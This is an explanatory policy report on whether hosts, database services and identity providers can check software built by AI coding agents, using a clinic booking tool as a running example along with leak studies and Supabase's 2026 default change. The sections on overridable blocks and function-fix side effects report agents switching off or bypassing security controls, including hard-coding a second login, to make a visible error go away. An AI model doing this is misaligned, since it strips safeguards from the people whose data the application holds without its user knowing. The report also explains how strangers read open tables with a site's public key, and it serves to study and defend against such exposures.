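# Hosting and Identity Platforms as Enforcement Points for Software Built by AI Agents

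## How software written by AI agents reaches its users

Agent-built software means applications written mostly by an AI agent on a person's instructions, often without anyone reading the code. An AI agent here is a language model connected to tools that let it create files, run commands and use online services. People use agents to make booking pages, stock lists, online shops and office dashboards, which they put on the internet for customers or colleagues.

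Several companies stand between the agent and those users. One runs the application on its servers, another may hold the data, and another may verify who is logging in. Each is a possible enforcement point, a place in the path from code to user where someone can apply a rule to the software. Whether these companies can and should act as a check on code that its own publisher has not read depends first on what each one handles. This is easiest to see by following one application all the way through.

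### A booking tool for a clinic

Suppose the manager of a small physiotherapy clinic, who has never programmed, wants patients to book their own appointments. She turns to an app builder, a service in which a user describes an application and an agent writes and publishes it. Lovable, a Swedish company, runs one of the best known; Replit and Base44 are others. She picks Lovable and writes that patients should choose a free slot and leave a name, a phone number and the reason for the visit, and that staff should see the day's appointments.

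Lovable now has her request. The company that supplies the language model usually has it too, because app builders commonly rent their models. Either company can refuse a prompt that plainly describes a fake bank login page, but they have no reason to refuse a request for a booking form, and there is no code to inspect yet.

Minutes later she has a working preview next to the chat window. Its code has a front end, which runs in the visitor's browser and displays the calendar, form and buttons, and a back end, which runs on servers elsewhere and holds the patients' names, numbers and complaints. Because the front end is on visitors' own machines, they can read it, alter it, or bypass it and send requests straight to the back end. Leaving the staff list off the patients' screens therefore doesn't protect it unless the back end also blocks their requests for it.

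Many such applications have very little back-end code. Supabase, a company that supplies ready-made databases and logins, shows an example on its home page, *The Postgres Development Platform*, in which a few lines of front-end code connect to the database with a key and fetch every row of a table. Each visitor's browser receives that key, so it is not secret. Protecting the clinic's patient list from strangers therefore depends on row-level security, the rules inside a database that decide which rows each visitor may read or change. If the agent got those rules wrong or left them out, the booking page still looks and works the same.

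The code sits in a repository, a store that keeps every past version. Lovable can copy it to GitHub, Microsoft's code-storage service. Sacra, a research firm that covers private companies, describes this as a way for developers to inspect and extend what a founder or product manager began. GitHub can scan the code it holds for leaked passwords and can remove a project. But a manager with no engineers has little reason to make the copy, and without it GitHub never receives the clinic's code.

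The build then turns the source code into the files that browsers and servers run. It usually pulls in packages, which are ready-made code that strangers have published. The app builder or host running the build has the full source and the list of packages, so it can stop the build if a package has a known flaw.

The finished application then goes to a hosting platform, a company such as Vercel, Cloudflare, Netlify or Supabase that runs other people's applications or databases on its servers. The host has access to both the application's code and its traffic. It can decline to publish the application, take it down later, or put a web application firewall in front of it to reject requests that look like attacks. A firewall works well against known, recognisable attacks, but it may miss a stranger's request for the clinic's patient list because that can look like any other request for data.

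The manager may not have to deal with another company for the database and login. Lovable Cloud, which Lovable launched in September 2025, bundles hosting, database, file storage and login. Sacra's *Supabase* explains that Supabase provides the underlying database and login and charges Lovable for the usage, and that the person making the application needs no Supabase account. Supabase can therefore examine how the clinic's tables and access rules are set up, and could refuse a dangerous setting, but its customer is Lovable and it has no direct dealings with the clinic.

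A login service like this is one type of identity platform, a service that establishes who a person, program or agent is and issues the credentials that determine what it may do. The clinic needs a second one when the manager wants bookings to appear in the staff's Google calendar. The application sends her to Google, which asks whether the application may edit her calendar. If she agrees, Google gives the application a token, a credential that grants limited access. This process uses OAuth, the standard that lets a user give an application access to an account at another service without sharing the password. Google can see which application is asking and what access it wants. It can refuse the request or cancel the token later, but it cannot see what the application does with the calendar entries once it has them.

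A few more companies may be involved in the last steps. A registrar sells the clinic its web address. It has the buyer's details and can suspend the address, but it doesn't handle the code. If the clinic takes deposits, a payment company processes them, and it may be the first business in the process to ask for proof of the clinic's identity. Lovable has offered a payments feature since February 2026, according to The Next Web. If the manager also wants a phone app, Apple or Google will inspect it (app review) before offering it in their stores. A web page doesn't need this approval and is probably enough for a booking tool.

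People with some technical skill often instead run a coding agent such as Anthropic's Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex. They choose the host, the database and other services separately, or let the agent choose. Cloudflare (2026) now also lets an agent open a hosting account, buy a domain and publish on the user's behalf. The companies involved are much the same as for the clinic, except that there is no app builder between them and the user.

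### How much software agents build

There is no good count of agent-built applications. The available figures come from companies that each count the kind of event they handle, and most of those companies sell services to people who use agents.

Agents' share is highest for databases. At Neon, a database service that Databricks bought in 2025, the share of new databases created by agents rose from 0.1% to 80% in two years, according to SiliconANGLE's *Databricks reports finds surge in AI agent adoption despite governance bottlenecks* (2026). The figure comes from Neon's own activity records. The consultancy Smartbridge, in *The State of AI Agents in 2026*, dates it to October 2025 and warns against treating it as a measure of all company databases. For Supabase, Knight (2026), in *Supabase rebuilds its backend for agent-native governance*, puts the share at about 60% in December 2026, while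 Sacra puts it at roughly 70% of the 4 to 5 million databases launched there each month.

A loose definition may explain part of that gap. In June, Paul Copplestone, Supabase's chief executive, spoke of databases launched "by some sort of AI tool", as quoted in *Supabase doubles valuation to $10B in 8 months*. In August he acknowledged that exact attribution to AI is hard to define, according to Arkolith's *Supabase Says AI Tools Push It Past 1M Databases a Week*. A new database is also not necessarily part of a live application. Copplestone (2026), in *Supabase is acquiring Turso*, lists prototypes and explorations among the things agents create databases for.

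Vercel counts a deployment each time a person or program sends it a version of an application to run. In June 2026 Vercel said that agents triggered more than half of deployments, up from under 3% six months earlier, and its figure for September was still "more than 50%". One project can produce many deployments because Vercel creates a preview address for every saved change. Earlier that year, when the agents' share was about 30%, Vercel's *Agentic Infrastructure* attributed 75% of agent deployments to Claude Code and only 6% to Lovable and Vercel's own app builder, v0, combined. A good part of Vercel's growth therefore probably comes from programmers working faster, and only a small part from non-programmers such as clinic managers.

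GitHub counts pull requests, which are proposed changes to a project's code that someone can review before they are merged. Agents wrote the first draft of more than 40% of pull requests in September 2026, up from 17% in March, according to the company's annual figures (Rojas, 2026, *GitHub's own data shows coding agents opened 110 million pull requests*). The share includes only the agents GitHub can detect, so the company treats it as a minimum.

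Outside checks give lower numbers. Amplifying (2026), which tracks coding agents, sampled the 1,990 most recent public pull requests on 1 December and found visible signs of an agent on 17.8%. It can't see private projects or agents that leave no public marks, whereas GitHub's activity totals generally include private projects, according to EconoTimes' *More Than 40% of September GitHub Pull Requests* (2026). The share is smaller still for commits, which are individual saved changes. Conffab's *damn claude, that’s a lot of commits* (2026) puts AI tools at roughly 5% of public commits in mid-March, while GitHub reports 17% of pull requests for that month. *Agentic Much?* (2026), an academic study, counts whole projects and estimates from traces in files and commits that 22% to 29% of 128,018 GitHub projects had adopted a coding agent by February 2026. These results do not contradict each other,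 but quoting one of them as "the share of software written by AI" leaves out whether it counts pull requests, commits or projects.

They are also weak evidence of whether anybody read the code. Rojas points out that a pull request started by an agent still goes through the project's ordinary review. For publishers like the clinic manager, the app builders' own numbers are a better guide. Lovable had more than 50 million projects by June 2026, with about a million new ones each week, and Sacra reports more than 70 million by September. Four in five people who build on it have no technical background, according to the company announcement reproduced in CommunityOne's *50M Projects Built on Lovable*. That share presumably comes from Lovable's May survey of some 14,300 users, and those who responded may not be representative. The project count will include many abandoned drafts, but Lovable's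 projects were drawing 720 million visits a month in June, so many of them have real users.

### What changes when the author is an agent

Supabase launches about 4.5 million databases a month. If a person spent ten minutes on each, the work would take 750,000 hours, or nearly 4,700 full-time staff. At that volume, any check that covers everything has to be automatic, and people can review only a small, selected fraction.

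AI agents can build and release software so quickly that there is no longer a delay in which someone might notice problems. A clinic that wanted a booking tool in 2020 would have hired a developer or bought a product. Either way, it would have taken weeks, and someone with training would have looked at the result. On Vercel, an agent can now write the code, test it at a preview address and release it to the public "all without human intervention", in Vercel's words. The application keeps changing just as quickly after release. Each time the clinic's manager asks for a reminder message or a new form field, the agent rewrites part of the code, so the version someone checked last week may no longer be the one running.

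Some people who publish software built by agents cannot read its code. In *Security Governance at the Speed of Vibe Coding* ("vibe coding" is the popular name for building software by prompting), the security specialist Lenny Zeltser argues that company security rules have always assumed that someone vetted the vendor, reviewed the code, maintains the software and manages the servers. An application that an employee makes with an agent can violate all four assumptions. Zeltser cites a survey by the software company Retool in which 60% of respondents had built software outside their IT department's oversight in the past year. He also cites a Stanford study in which developers with AI assistants wrote less secure code and rated it as more secure. People with no training seem unlikely to judge security better, though the study did not test them.

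This weakens warnings in particular. If Lovable or Supabase warns the clinic manager that a table lacks an access policy, she cannot judge how serious that is. She can dismiss the warning or paste it into the chat and ask the agent to fix it, but then the agent that made the mistake also decides what counts as a fix. When she leaves the clinic, the tool may well keep running with nobody responsible for it.

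The last change is that the same mistakes recur across applications. Ten thousand programmers writing ten thousand booking tools will make many different errors, but a few agents given similar prompts and the same ready-made database will tend to repeat the same one. Agent use is concentrated: of the 225.8 million public commits and pull requests that Amplifying could attribute to an agent, 83% came from Claude Code. The units differ between agents, so the exact share means less than the concentration. If an agent habitually leaves the access rules off a table of appointments, the clinic's application has that flaw, and so may those of hairdressers, tutors and garages that asked for much the same thing. An attacker who finds it once can write a script that tries the same request on every application with the same structure. This exposes even a clinic with forty patients, which would hardly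 be worth targeting individually.

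## What makes a platform an effective enforcement point

Repeated mistakes can be easy to fix if one company runs the part of the application that contains them. If Supabase changed the default behavior of new tables, every application started on Supabase afterwards would get the change. A platform can't necessarily make such a fix just because it sits somewhere between the code and the user.

GitHub is an enforcement point, but a rule applied there would miss the clinic's booking tool. A chokepoint is an enforcement point that most of the relevant software has to pass through and cannot easily avoid. A gatekeeper is a company that controls such a point and uses it to keep certain things out, either by choice or because the law requires it. A database service that held data for a million applications but checked none of those applications would be a chokepoint without a gatekeeper.

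### Kraakman's conditions

The psychologist Kurt Lewin coined the term in 1947 for the wife or mother who decides which food reaches the family table, according to Laidlaw (2010), in *A framework for identifying Internet information gatekeepers*. Its legal meaning comes largely from Kraakman (1986), in *Gatekeepers*, an article about when the law should penalise someone who did not commit a wrong but could have prevented it. Kraakman had in mind people such as the accountants and lawyers of a fraudulent company, who can disrupt the fraud by refusing to work on it. Zittrain (2006), in *A History of Online Gatekeeping*, applies the theory to internet companies and lists Kraakman's four conditions for imposing such a duty:

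1. The misconduct is serious, and no practicable penalty on the wrongdoer deters it.
2. The potential gatekeepers have too little incentive of their own to stop it.
3. They can and will stop it reliably, whatever the wrongdoer wants and whatever alternatives the market offers.
4. Legal rules can get them to detect it at a reasonable cost.

Kraakman also considered the harm to innocent people, such as honest customers whom an overly cautious gatekeeper turns away. Laidlaw thinks the older theory still gives them too little weight, because it treats the people subject to a gatekeeper's decisions as possible wrongdoers and pays little attention to their rights.

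Gatekeepers differ in how much they do. In Kraakman's terms, a whistleblower reports suspected wrongdoing to the authorities, a bouncer turns people away on simple grounds, and a chaperone knows a client well enough to monitor and influence them. Zittrain doubted that online services could be chaperones, because they would have to know and judge everything their customers posted. A host that removes a page after a complaint is a bouncer. An app builder is closer to a chaperone than any service Zittrain described, because its agent wrote the code and it has the conversation in which the manager explained what she wanted.

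Kraakman's theory concerns people who know they are doing wrong. The clinic manager doesn't know she is, so the conditions apply to her differently. Penalties won't deter a mistake she cannot see, but she also doesn't want to get around a control that would correct it. A criminal who asks an agent for a fake bank page is much closer to the wrongdoer Kraakman had in mind. Many disagreements about platform enforcement come from picturing only one of these two people.

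### What carries over from AI training

The closest precedent in AI policy is Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024), in *Governing Through the Cloud*. It concerns compute providers, the companies that rent out the large data centres in which developers train and run AI models, and it proposes four roles for them:

- **Securer:** protect models and data from theft and attack.
- **Record keeper:** keep information on who used how much computing power.
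- **Verifier:** check customers' identities and some facts about what they are running.
- **Enforcer:** limit or cut off customers who break the rules.

Heim and colleagues compare this with airlines, which check passengers' identities and deny some of them boarding, and with banks' duties against money laundering.

Each role has a counterpart in ordinary hosting. A host can filter attacks, record who published which version and when, check an application's settings, and suspend it. After a leak, these records may be the only way to find out when the flaw appeared and which other applications share it.

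Heim and colleagues' method of identifying risky customers does not work for agent-built applications. It relies on computing hardware being easy to detect, measure and withhold, and on a few companies supplying most of it. The customers they want to regulate run workloads costing tens of millions of dollars or more, so a provider can find them from bills and basic usage data. A booking tool that exposes patient data uses no more computing power than one that protects it. The proposal also deliberately leaves out small customers, who account for most of the problem with agent-built applications.

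Ordinary platforms do have better access to what their customers run. Heim and colleagues note that a compute provider cannot currently verify details such as the type of training data without direct access to the customer's code and data. A host already has the code it runs, and a managed database service holds the tables. But using that access means examining the affairs of millions of small customers, so the loss of privacy is much greater.

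*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) extends the argument from the training of models to their everyday use. The same companies can act, but checks designed for a few large buyers must now handle huge numbers of small requests, many of them sent by programs. Ansari rated twenty possible controls and found that fifteen already had a technical basis in commercial products. That readiness holds only when the company deploying the model cooperates and the user has low or medium capability. No control was adequate against a state-level deployer. Controls on ordinary hosting are probably similar in that they work much better against careless users than against determined ones.

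### The argument and its weak points

The case for platform enforcement rests on four premises:

1. Most agent-built software passes through a few platforms.
2. The platform can detect or prevent the harm in question.
3. People cannot cheaply avoid the control.
4. The platform has a reason or a duty to act.

There is decent evidence of crowding. The Israeli security firm Red Access found 380,000 publicly accessible assets built with the tools of four companies, Lovable, Base44, Replit and Netlify, and about 5,000 of them contained sensitive corporate data, according to Axios' *AI vibe-coding apps leak sensitive data* (2026). But most of the available figures have the wrong denominator for the first premise. The agents' share of deployments at Vercel measures how much of Vercel's business comes from agents, not how much of the agents' output goes to Vercel. Amplifying attributes 94% of visible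 agent output on public GitHub to Claude Code, Cursor and Replit Agent, but code from Claude Code or Cursor can go to any host, or to none. The premise is most likely to hold for people like the clinic manager, who publish wherever their app builder publishes.

The evidence against the second premise is stronger. In *Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications*, Deng, Fan and Meng (2026) collected 9,041 open-source applications written almost entirely by Claude Code or Lovable and audited 200 that were live on the internet. AI auditors proposed flaws, and two human reviewers confirmed each one. The audit found 1,186 flaws, and 91% of the audited applications had at least one. Only 11% of the flaws were in configuration, the part that a platform can most easily check without understanding the application. Of the 339 flaws that let people see or do things they shouldn't, 261 were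 in back-end code and one was in configuration.

That last figure may understate what a database company can catch, because developers write row-level security rules as code and a missing rule could count as a back-end flaw. Still, finding most of these mistakes requires a person or program to work out who is supposed to see what, which is expensive. The audit used 2.85 billion tokens (the word fragments in which AI companies measure and bill usage), or about 14 million per application. Nearly half of the distinct candidate flaws failed the later checks, so a platform that blocked applications based on the raw reports would be wrong very often. The premise holds up better for prevention, because a safe default protects a table without anyone detecting that it was open.

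The third premise concerns avoidance, which used to take effort. An owner who wanted to move an application to another host had to rewrite settings and copy data. Now the owner can ask an agent to do it, or to set up a private server that no hosting platform checks. In Zittrain's account of file sharing, the US Supreme Court's 2005 ruling against the company Grokster had no practical effect on the use of such software, and the newest systems had no central company to sue. But easy avoidance matters mainly for people who want to avoid the control. The clinic manager may not know which company holds her database. The danger in her case is that the agent gets around the control on her behalf without telling her.

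On the fourth premise, *The Limits of Gatekeeper Liability* (Tuch, 2017) lists well-known reasons to doubt gatekeepers' motives: they depend financially on the clients they are supposed to monitor, they may care more about escaping liability than about preventing harm, and several of them often work on the same transaction. These reasons all apply here. App builders want people to publish, and Red Access said that some of their tools made applications public by default. When an app builder, a database company and a host are all involved, each can assume that another is checking.

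The law can also discourage checking. In 1991 an American court treated the online service CompuServe as a passive distributor and found it not liable for a defamatory newsletter. In 1995 another court treated its competitor Prodigy as a publisher because Prodigy screened its message boards. According to Zittrain, the second court acknowledged that Prodigy might now prefer to screen less. Congress overrode the Prodigy ruling in 1996. A later section covers platforms' current duties.

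The case for platform enforcement holds even when platforms have weak incentives to enforce, because under Kraakman's second condition weak incentives are a reason to create a legal duty. *The New Gatekeepers*, an article by the legal scholar Rory Van Loo, describes how regulators in other industries require firms to reserve the right in their contracts to inspect third parties, and to pressure or punish violators. Van Loo warns that such a duty, if badly designed, creates "an expansive area of unaccountable authority".

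### Four applications

The premises can hold for one harm and fail for another on the same platform, so it helps to test them on particular applications.

The first case, the clinic's booking tool with its patient table left open, meets all four premises. Exposures like this have happened at scale. Deng and colleagues cite a public vulnerability record from 2025 that describes Lovable-generated sites whose inadequate row-level rules let strangers read data without logging in. The database company can see that the rule is missing without knowing anything about physiotherapy. It may have to guess whether a table is meant to be public, but that is easy to guess for a table of patients with a column for phone numbers. The manager would want the hole closed, and the company would want to avoid bad publicity.

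Suppose an online shop runs a half-price sale and also gives loyal customers 20% off. The owner meant customers to get one discount or the other, but the agent wrote code that applies both, so a £40 jumper sells for £16 instead of £20. The same code would be correct for the many shops that combine discounts on purpose. The host can't detect the error even with all the code, because only the owner knows the rule it breaks. The app builder might detect it if the owner mentioned the rule in the chat. The platform also has little reason to look, since the owner bears the loss and will probably notice it. The second premise fails here, and the fourth is weak.

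A page that imitates a bank's login form is much easier to recognise. The host can compare its logo, wording and address with the real bank's, and the bank will readily report it. But removing the page is a weak control because the criminal wants to avoid it and can have an agent publish the same page elsewhere within minutes. Removal still shortens the time each page can collect passwords, and checks on new customers make replacement accounts harder to get.

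The last example is a location tracker that is sold to worried parents but that a man uses to follow his former partner. Its code has no flaws and its database is properly locked, so it would pass every security check that the booking tool failed. The same program is harmless in a family whose members have agreed to it, and a platform can't see from the code whether they have. It would learn about the abuse mostly from how the seller advertises the tool or from a victim's complaint. Laidlaw's concern about rights matters most in a case like this, because a host that judges purposes is deciding what people may build.

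| | Host | Database provider | Identity provider | App store |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Booking tool with an open table** | The code; possibly not the traffic, if browsers contact the database directly | The missing access rule and the requests for patients' records | Who logged in, but not what they read | A working booking form |
| **Shop with a pricing flaw** | The faulty calculation, which looks deliberate | Orders and prices, with nothing to show that a price is wrong | Customers' logins | A working checkout |
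| **Phishing page** | The copied logo and wording, the address and the account that published it | Perhaps a table filling with passwords | Later sign-ins to the real accounts from unfamiliar devices | Usually nothing, because a web page needs no store |
| **Tracker used for stalking** | Sound code, and the sales page if it is hosted there too | Location records, properly protected | Which accounts and data the tool asks to use | The description, the permissions requested and users' complaints |

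### Warnings, overridable blocks and fixed blocks

A platform that spots a problem must decide how firmly to act. If the clinic's agent creates a patient table that anyone can read, a database company could issue a warning and let the table go live. It could use an overridable block, which refuses the table until the customer or the customer's agent changes a setting. Or it could use a fixed block, which the customer cannot switch off.

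For human programmers, a block that can be overridden is often a good compromise, because the effort of switching it off gives them a moment to ask why it is there. An agent told to produce a working booking page treats the refusal as another error to get past. It usually has the same credentials as its user, so it can find the relevant switch in the documentation, turn the block off and carry on within seconds.

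Deng and colleagues found signs of this behaviour, which they call function-fix side effects. They traced 100 of their 1,186 flaws to changes that cleared a visible error by weakening or bypassing a security control, and rated 77 of the 100 as high or critical in severity. In one application, a Supabase login error had held up the work, and the fix added a second login with a username and password written into the code. The study started from flaws and traced their causes, so it cannot show how often agents respect a refusal. The example also shows a limit of fixed blocks. The new code bypassed Supabase's login without switching it off, so a block on changing the platform's own settings would not have stopped it.

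Fixed blocks also get in the way of legitimate uses. A café wants everyone to see its menu, and a database that never allowed public tables would make that needlessly difficult. Fixed blocks are best kept for things that almost nobody has a good reason to do.

A middle option is a block that a person can override but an agent cannot. The platform could send the override request to the manager's phone, which the agent can't access. The request would need to describe the risk in terms she can judge, such as "anyone on the internet will be able to read 412 patients' names and phone numbers" rather than "no row-level security policy on table". Although this means a person is asked, it is weaker than a fixed block because some people will approve whatever appears on their screen.

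### Whether to single out agent-built software

These differences suggest special rules for software written by agents, but such rules would need a way to recognise it. In the largest test so far, detection worked poorly. Horikawa, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Agent or Human?*, collected 7.8 million commits from 1,226 established open-source projects, removed the signatures that agents leave, and trained programs to tell agents' recent commits from people's. Agents had written 5.9% of the commits in the test data, or about 59 in every 1,000. For every 1,000 commits, the best detector would flag about 88, of which 29 would be agents' work and 59 people's, and it would miss 30 by agents. Some of the flagged commits counted as people's may be agents' work, because the study had to count any unsigned commit as human.

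On a platform where agents wrote 60% of the code, the same error rates would mean that more than 90% of flags were correct, but the detector would still miss half of the agents' commits. It would also be easy to fool, because most of the signal came from the length of the message describing each change, typically 73 words for Claude Code and 10 for people. When Horikawa and colleagues compared Claude Code's commits with human commits of similar size from the same project, using only the code, the detector did little better than chance. *Fingerprinting AI Coding Agents on GitHub* (2026) gives more reason for optimism, citing earlier work that distinguished ChatGPT's code from human code with 93% accuracy. But it also finds that commit messages identify agents better than code does, and a host that receives only the finished files never gets those messages.

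Labels work well when a tool adds them automatically. Khosravani and Mockus (2026), in *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source*, searched more than 180 million code repositories and found 385,668 commits marked "Generated by Replit", a label that Replit adds itself. Other tools are harder to detect. In the same data, 28,909 projects contained Cursor's settings files but had no commits that the search could attribute to Cursor. Counting only commits made under Claude Code's own account would have found 3% of the Claude Code commits that several methods found together. Users can also remove labels. Claude Code lets them replace its signature with any text, as Horikawa and colleagues note, and Cursor lets them turn its signature off.

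Asking contributors to disclose their use of AI gives patchy results. *We Permit the Use of AI, but [...]* (2026) examined 281 AI policies in popular open-source projects and found that 49% require disclosure. The Requests project, which maintains a widely used Python library, instead tells contributors to remove AI co-author tags and take responsibility for every line. Contributors may also ignore a request for disclosure. *Perspective on AI and quantum open-source software* (2026) looked at eight scientific Python projects that all request it and found that, in the median project, 4.56% of this year's pull requests included it. Some of the others may not have involved AI, but nobody can tell how many.

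People also disagree about what to declare. *The AI Attribution Paradox* (2025), a study of 14,300 commits, found that most developers acknowledged their AI tools in some way but very few credited them with writing code. One project in *AI Policy, Disclosure, and Human in the Loop* (2026) asks contributors to choose between "fully AI-generated", "mostly AI-generated" and "mostly human-written". Horikawa and colleagues describe a media player whose maintainer rejected an 8,770-line change as probably AI-generated. The contributor insisted that AI had only supplied autocompletion, and the evidence could not settle the dispute. Deng and colleagues avoided such arguments by counting an application as vibe-coded only if AI had written at least 90% of both its commits and its lines. That threshold is fine for research, but a law that used it would encourage people to edit a tenth of the code by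 hand to avoid the rule.

Platforms therefore have strong practical reasons to ignore whether a person or an agent wrote the code. A patient table left open to the public harms patients equally whoever wrote it, and a rule that burdens only code labelled as agent-built gives people a reason to remove the label. The argument for special rules is that agent-built software more often reaches the public without anyone having read its code, and that an agent can undo a safeguard faster than anyone can notice. Both arguments are right, but they apply to different decisions. Platforms can set the same rules for everyone about what an application may expose or run, and still treat agents differently when deciding who may switch off a protection, because that decision depends on who is making the request rather than who wrote the code.

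Platforms can often observe directly whether an agent is acting. An app builder can identify its own agent's actions, and Vercel already counts the deployments that agents start. But a user who finds the limits on agents annoying can give the agent a personal password or access key, and the agent's requests will then look like the user's own.

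## Safe defaults in databases and hosting

A default is the setting that applies when neither the user nor the agent chooses one, and it is the same for people and agents. In the clinic's booking tool, the most important default determines who can read a new database table.

### What a stranger can read

In an older design, the browser sends its requests to a program on the owner's server, and only that program can reach the database. The program checks who is asking before it fetches anything. Applications like the clinic's have no such program, so the visitor's browser reaches the database through the Data API, a ready-made Supabase interface.

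Each request carries the public key that every visitor's browser receives. This key identifies the database but not the visitor. A visitor who logs in also sends a token that identifies them. Supabase also issues secret keys for use on servers. These bypass the row rules, so an agent that mistakenly puts one in front-end code gives every visitor full access.

Two settings determine what a database returns to a visitor. A grant controls whether a group of visitors, such as everyone who has not logged in, may read, add, change or delete rows in a table. Row-level security then controls which rows they get.

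Suppose the clinic starts sending invoices, and the agent creates a table for them:

| Invoice | Patient | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amira | £60 |
| 2 | Amira | £45 |
| 3 | Ben | £80 |

The booking page shows patients their own invoices after they log in. A stranger ignores the page, copies the public key from its code and asks the Data API for every row of the table. The answer depends on the settings:

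| Setting | The stranger gets | Amira, logged in, can get |
|---|---|---|
| Exposed, no row-level security | All three invoices | All three invoices |
| Exposed, with an own-rows rule | An empty list | Invoices 1 and 2 |
| Exposed, with a rule that admits everyone | All three invoices | All three invoices |
| Not exposed (no grant) | An error | An error |

In the first case, Amira's page may still look right, because its code requests only her invoices. The stranger can leave out that filter and read other people's invoices too. If the grant also allows changes, the stranger can set Ben's bill to £0 or delete it.

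The own-rows rule makes the database compare the logged-in user's ID with the ID stored in each row. A stranger who hasn't logged in has no ID to match. Opening an account doesn't help, because none of the invoices belong to the new account.

A table with row-level security switched on still admits everyone if its rule's condition is "true". An agent might write such a rule to fix a page that shows no data. A check that only tests whether row-level security is on would pass this table. A common variant admits everyone who is logged in, but if the clinic lets anybody register, the stranger can get in with just an email address.

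Without a grant, the database rejects the request before checking any rows. Nobody can steal the invoices this way, but Amira can't see hers either, so someone has to add a grant before the page will work. In the other three cases her page can look the same, so testing it from her account would not reveal which one the clinic has.

### How often applications leave data open

The security researcher Matt Palmer discovered the pattern in Lovable's applications in 2025, finding 303 endpoints (addresses that return data) open to anyone across 170 applications, according to Plushcap's *superblocks lovable vulnerability explained how 170 apps were exposed*. Social media posts collected in Intruder's *CVE-2025-48757* (2025) put the sample at 1,645 applications showcased on Lovable, so about one in ten had open endpoints. CVE-2025-48757 is the flaw's entry in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities,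 where it has a severity score of 9.3 out of 10. The entry covers writing to tables as well as reading them. Lovable disputes the entry on grounds that concern liability.

Showcased applications are not a random sample, because their owners thought them good enough to display. Popular applications can also be unsafe. Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that went viral in early 2026, ran on a Supabase database that anyone could read and alter. The security company Wiz found private messages, 35,000 email addresses and 1.5 million access tokens in it, and Moltbook's team secured the database within hours, according to Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook*.

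Press reports of Red Access's count in May 2026 differ on what the figure of 5,000 refers to. Axios gives it as the number of assets with sensitive corporate data, but WIRED reported that more than 5,000 applications had essentially no login or other protection, and that close to 2,000 of those appeared to expose private data, according to PPC Land's *vibe coded apps are exposing corporate and personal data*. About 2,000 is the better figure for private data exposed, because WIRED counts those applications separately from the unprotected applications as a whole. Axios's reporters opened several of the applications themselves and found a Brazilian bank's internal finances, a health company's list of active clinical trials and a British cabinet supplier's conversations with customers.

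UpGuard, another security company, looked at Supabase. It collected about 300,000 web domains that showed signs of using the service, took the public key from each site's code and requested a table called "users", a common table name. If that table didn't exist, the database's reply sometimes included the name of one that did. UpGuard found 16,326 databases with tables that anyone could read, or about 5% of the domains, according to Antipov (2026), in *ИИ собрал приложение, но забыл закрыть базу*. The true number is probably higher, because the test would have missed tables with unusual names.

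Abbi Labs' *security monitoring for AI-built apps* reports that 9,104 of these databases held personal data. The count is somewhat uncertain because UpGuard mostly inferred the contents from table and column names and did not download everything. It checked a few databases closely. One belonged to a service for creators of adult content and held the records of 65,467 users, including dates of birth, details from identity documents and payment details, along with more than 100,000 private messages. Another exposed data on nearly 5,000 clients of a service for people moving to Canada, including 884 passwords in plain text. A third, linked to an African country's consular service, exposed personal details and addresses for 25,000 people. UpGuard's sample includes sites written by people as well as by agents, so the 5% is not a rate for agent-built software.

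In November 2026, the German security firm Crissy Field and the newspaper Handelsblatt published the largest study of a single app builder, Lovable. They found 159,041 Lovable projects in Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and examined the 34,545 that used Supabase. Of these, 24,664 sent database records to the browser on the first visit, before any login. The records included email addresses on 7,403 sites, according to KIberblick's *Lovable-Apps* (2026).

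The 24,664 sites make up 71% of those examined, but this is not a leak rate, because some database records, such as a restaurant's menu, a shop's catalogue or a clinic's opening hours, are meant to be seen without logging in. The email addresses also include public contact addresses and test data, as Crissy Field acknowledged. The firm used an automatic classifier to pick out privacy-sensitive sites, and the roughly 4,000 it flagged are a better indication of harm. *Lovable AI Data Leak* (Ganglani, 2026) describes these as 15.9% of all Lovable applications using Supabase, but that percentage fits their share of the 24,664 sites that returned records. Their share of all 34,545 sites examined is nearer 12%. The exposed records included more than 80,000 forum profiles, 200,000 chat messages and 1,000 entries with passport numbers.

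Crissy Field left out Lovable's own database service, which the clinic in the running example uses, so the study can't show whether applications like the clinic's are safer than the ones it examined. Crissy Field also did not download whole databases, and Common Crawl is not a representative sample of Lovable's projects.

A smaller scan shows how much the result depends on the test. Symbiotic Security, which also sells security tools, checked 1,072 vibe-coded sites. Its report, *we scanned 1 072 vibe coded apps 98 had security flaws*, counted 39 sites (under 4%) with tables that anyone could read in full and 172 where anyone could delete records. It would be odd if strangers could delete so much more than they can read. One possible explanation is that row-level security usually hides forbidden rows without refusing the request. If a stranger tried to delete Ben's invoice under the own-rows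 rule, the database would remove nothing but report no error. A scanner that counts accepted requests would then wrongly report that strangers can delete records.

Most of these figures come from companies that sell protection against the problem they measured. None of the samples represents agent-built software as a whole, so the figures of 10% in 2025 and 5% in 2026 don't show that things have improved. The confirmed cases, however, don't depend on the sampling. Thousands of live applications return private records to anyone who sends a request with a key that the site supplies, and the same mistake recurs across companies, countries and years.

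### Supabase's change of default

Supabase already had safer settings before 2026, but they mostly helped people who worked by hand. In 2025 it made row-level security automatic for tables created in its dashboard, the web page where owners manage a database. But agents create tables with code, and owners had to switch on automatic protection for those tables themselves (Supabase, 2026). The company also labelled unprotected tables in the dashboard and emailed their owners, but such warnings do little for people like the clinic manager.

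Each new table in the part of the database that the Data API normally serves came with grants that let anyone read, add, change and delete rows, even without logging in. Row-level security was the only protection, so the data was exposed if the agent didn't turn it on.

In April 2026 Supabase announced that it would stop adding these grants. Supabase (2026) gave the reason in its notice of the change: when the service launched, a person reviewed each new table and secured it, but agents and scripts now create many tables that nobody reviews. The new setting arrived in stages:

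- **28 April:** owners could choose it when they created a project.
- **30 May:** it started to become the default for new projects, over a few weeks.
- **30 October:** Supabase extended it to existing projects.

A new table now starts out unexposed, as in the fourth row of the clinic example. This is true however the table is created, because the database itself refuses access without a grant. The new default closes the gap left by the dashboard setting.

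Tables that already existed kept their grants, even after 30 October. If the clinic's invoice table was open in September, it is still open now, and only new tables the agent creates will start closed. Supabase had a good reason to keep the existing grants, because withdrawing them all at once would have broken any working application that relied on one, including menus and catalogues that are rightly public. But the change did not protect the databases that UpGuard and Crissy Field had found.

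Supabase could have treated old tables more selectively. A table with no row-level security, a grant for anonymous visitors and a column called "passport_number" is very unlikely to be public on purpose. The company could warn the owners of such tables and close public access after a deadline, without changing tables of data meant to be public, such as menus. Some working applications would still break, so there would need to be a quick way to restore access.

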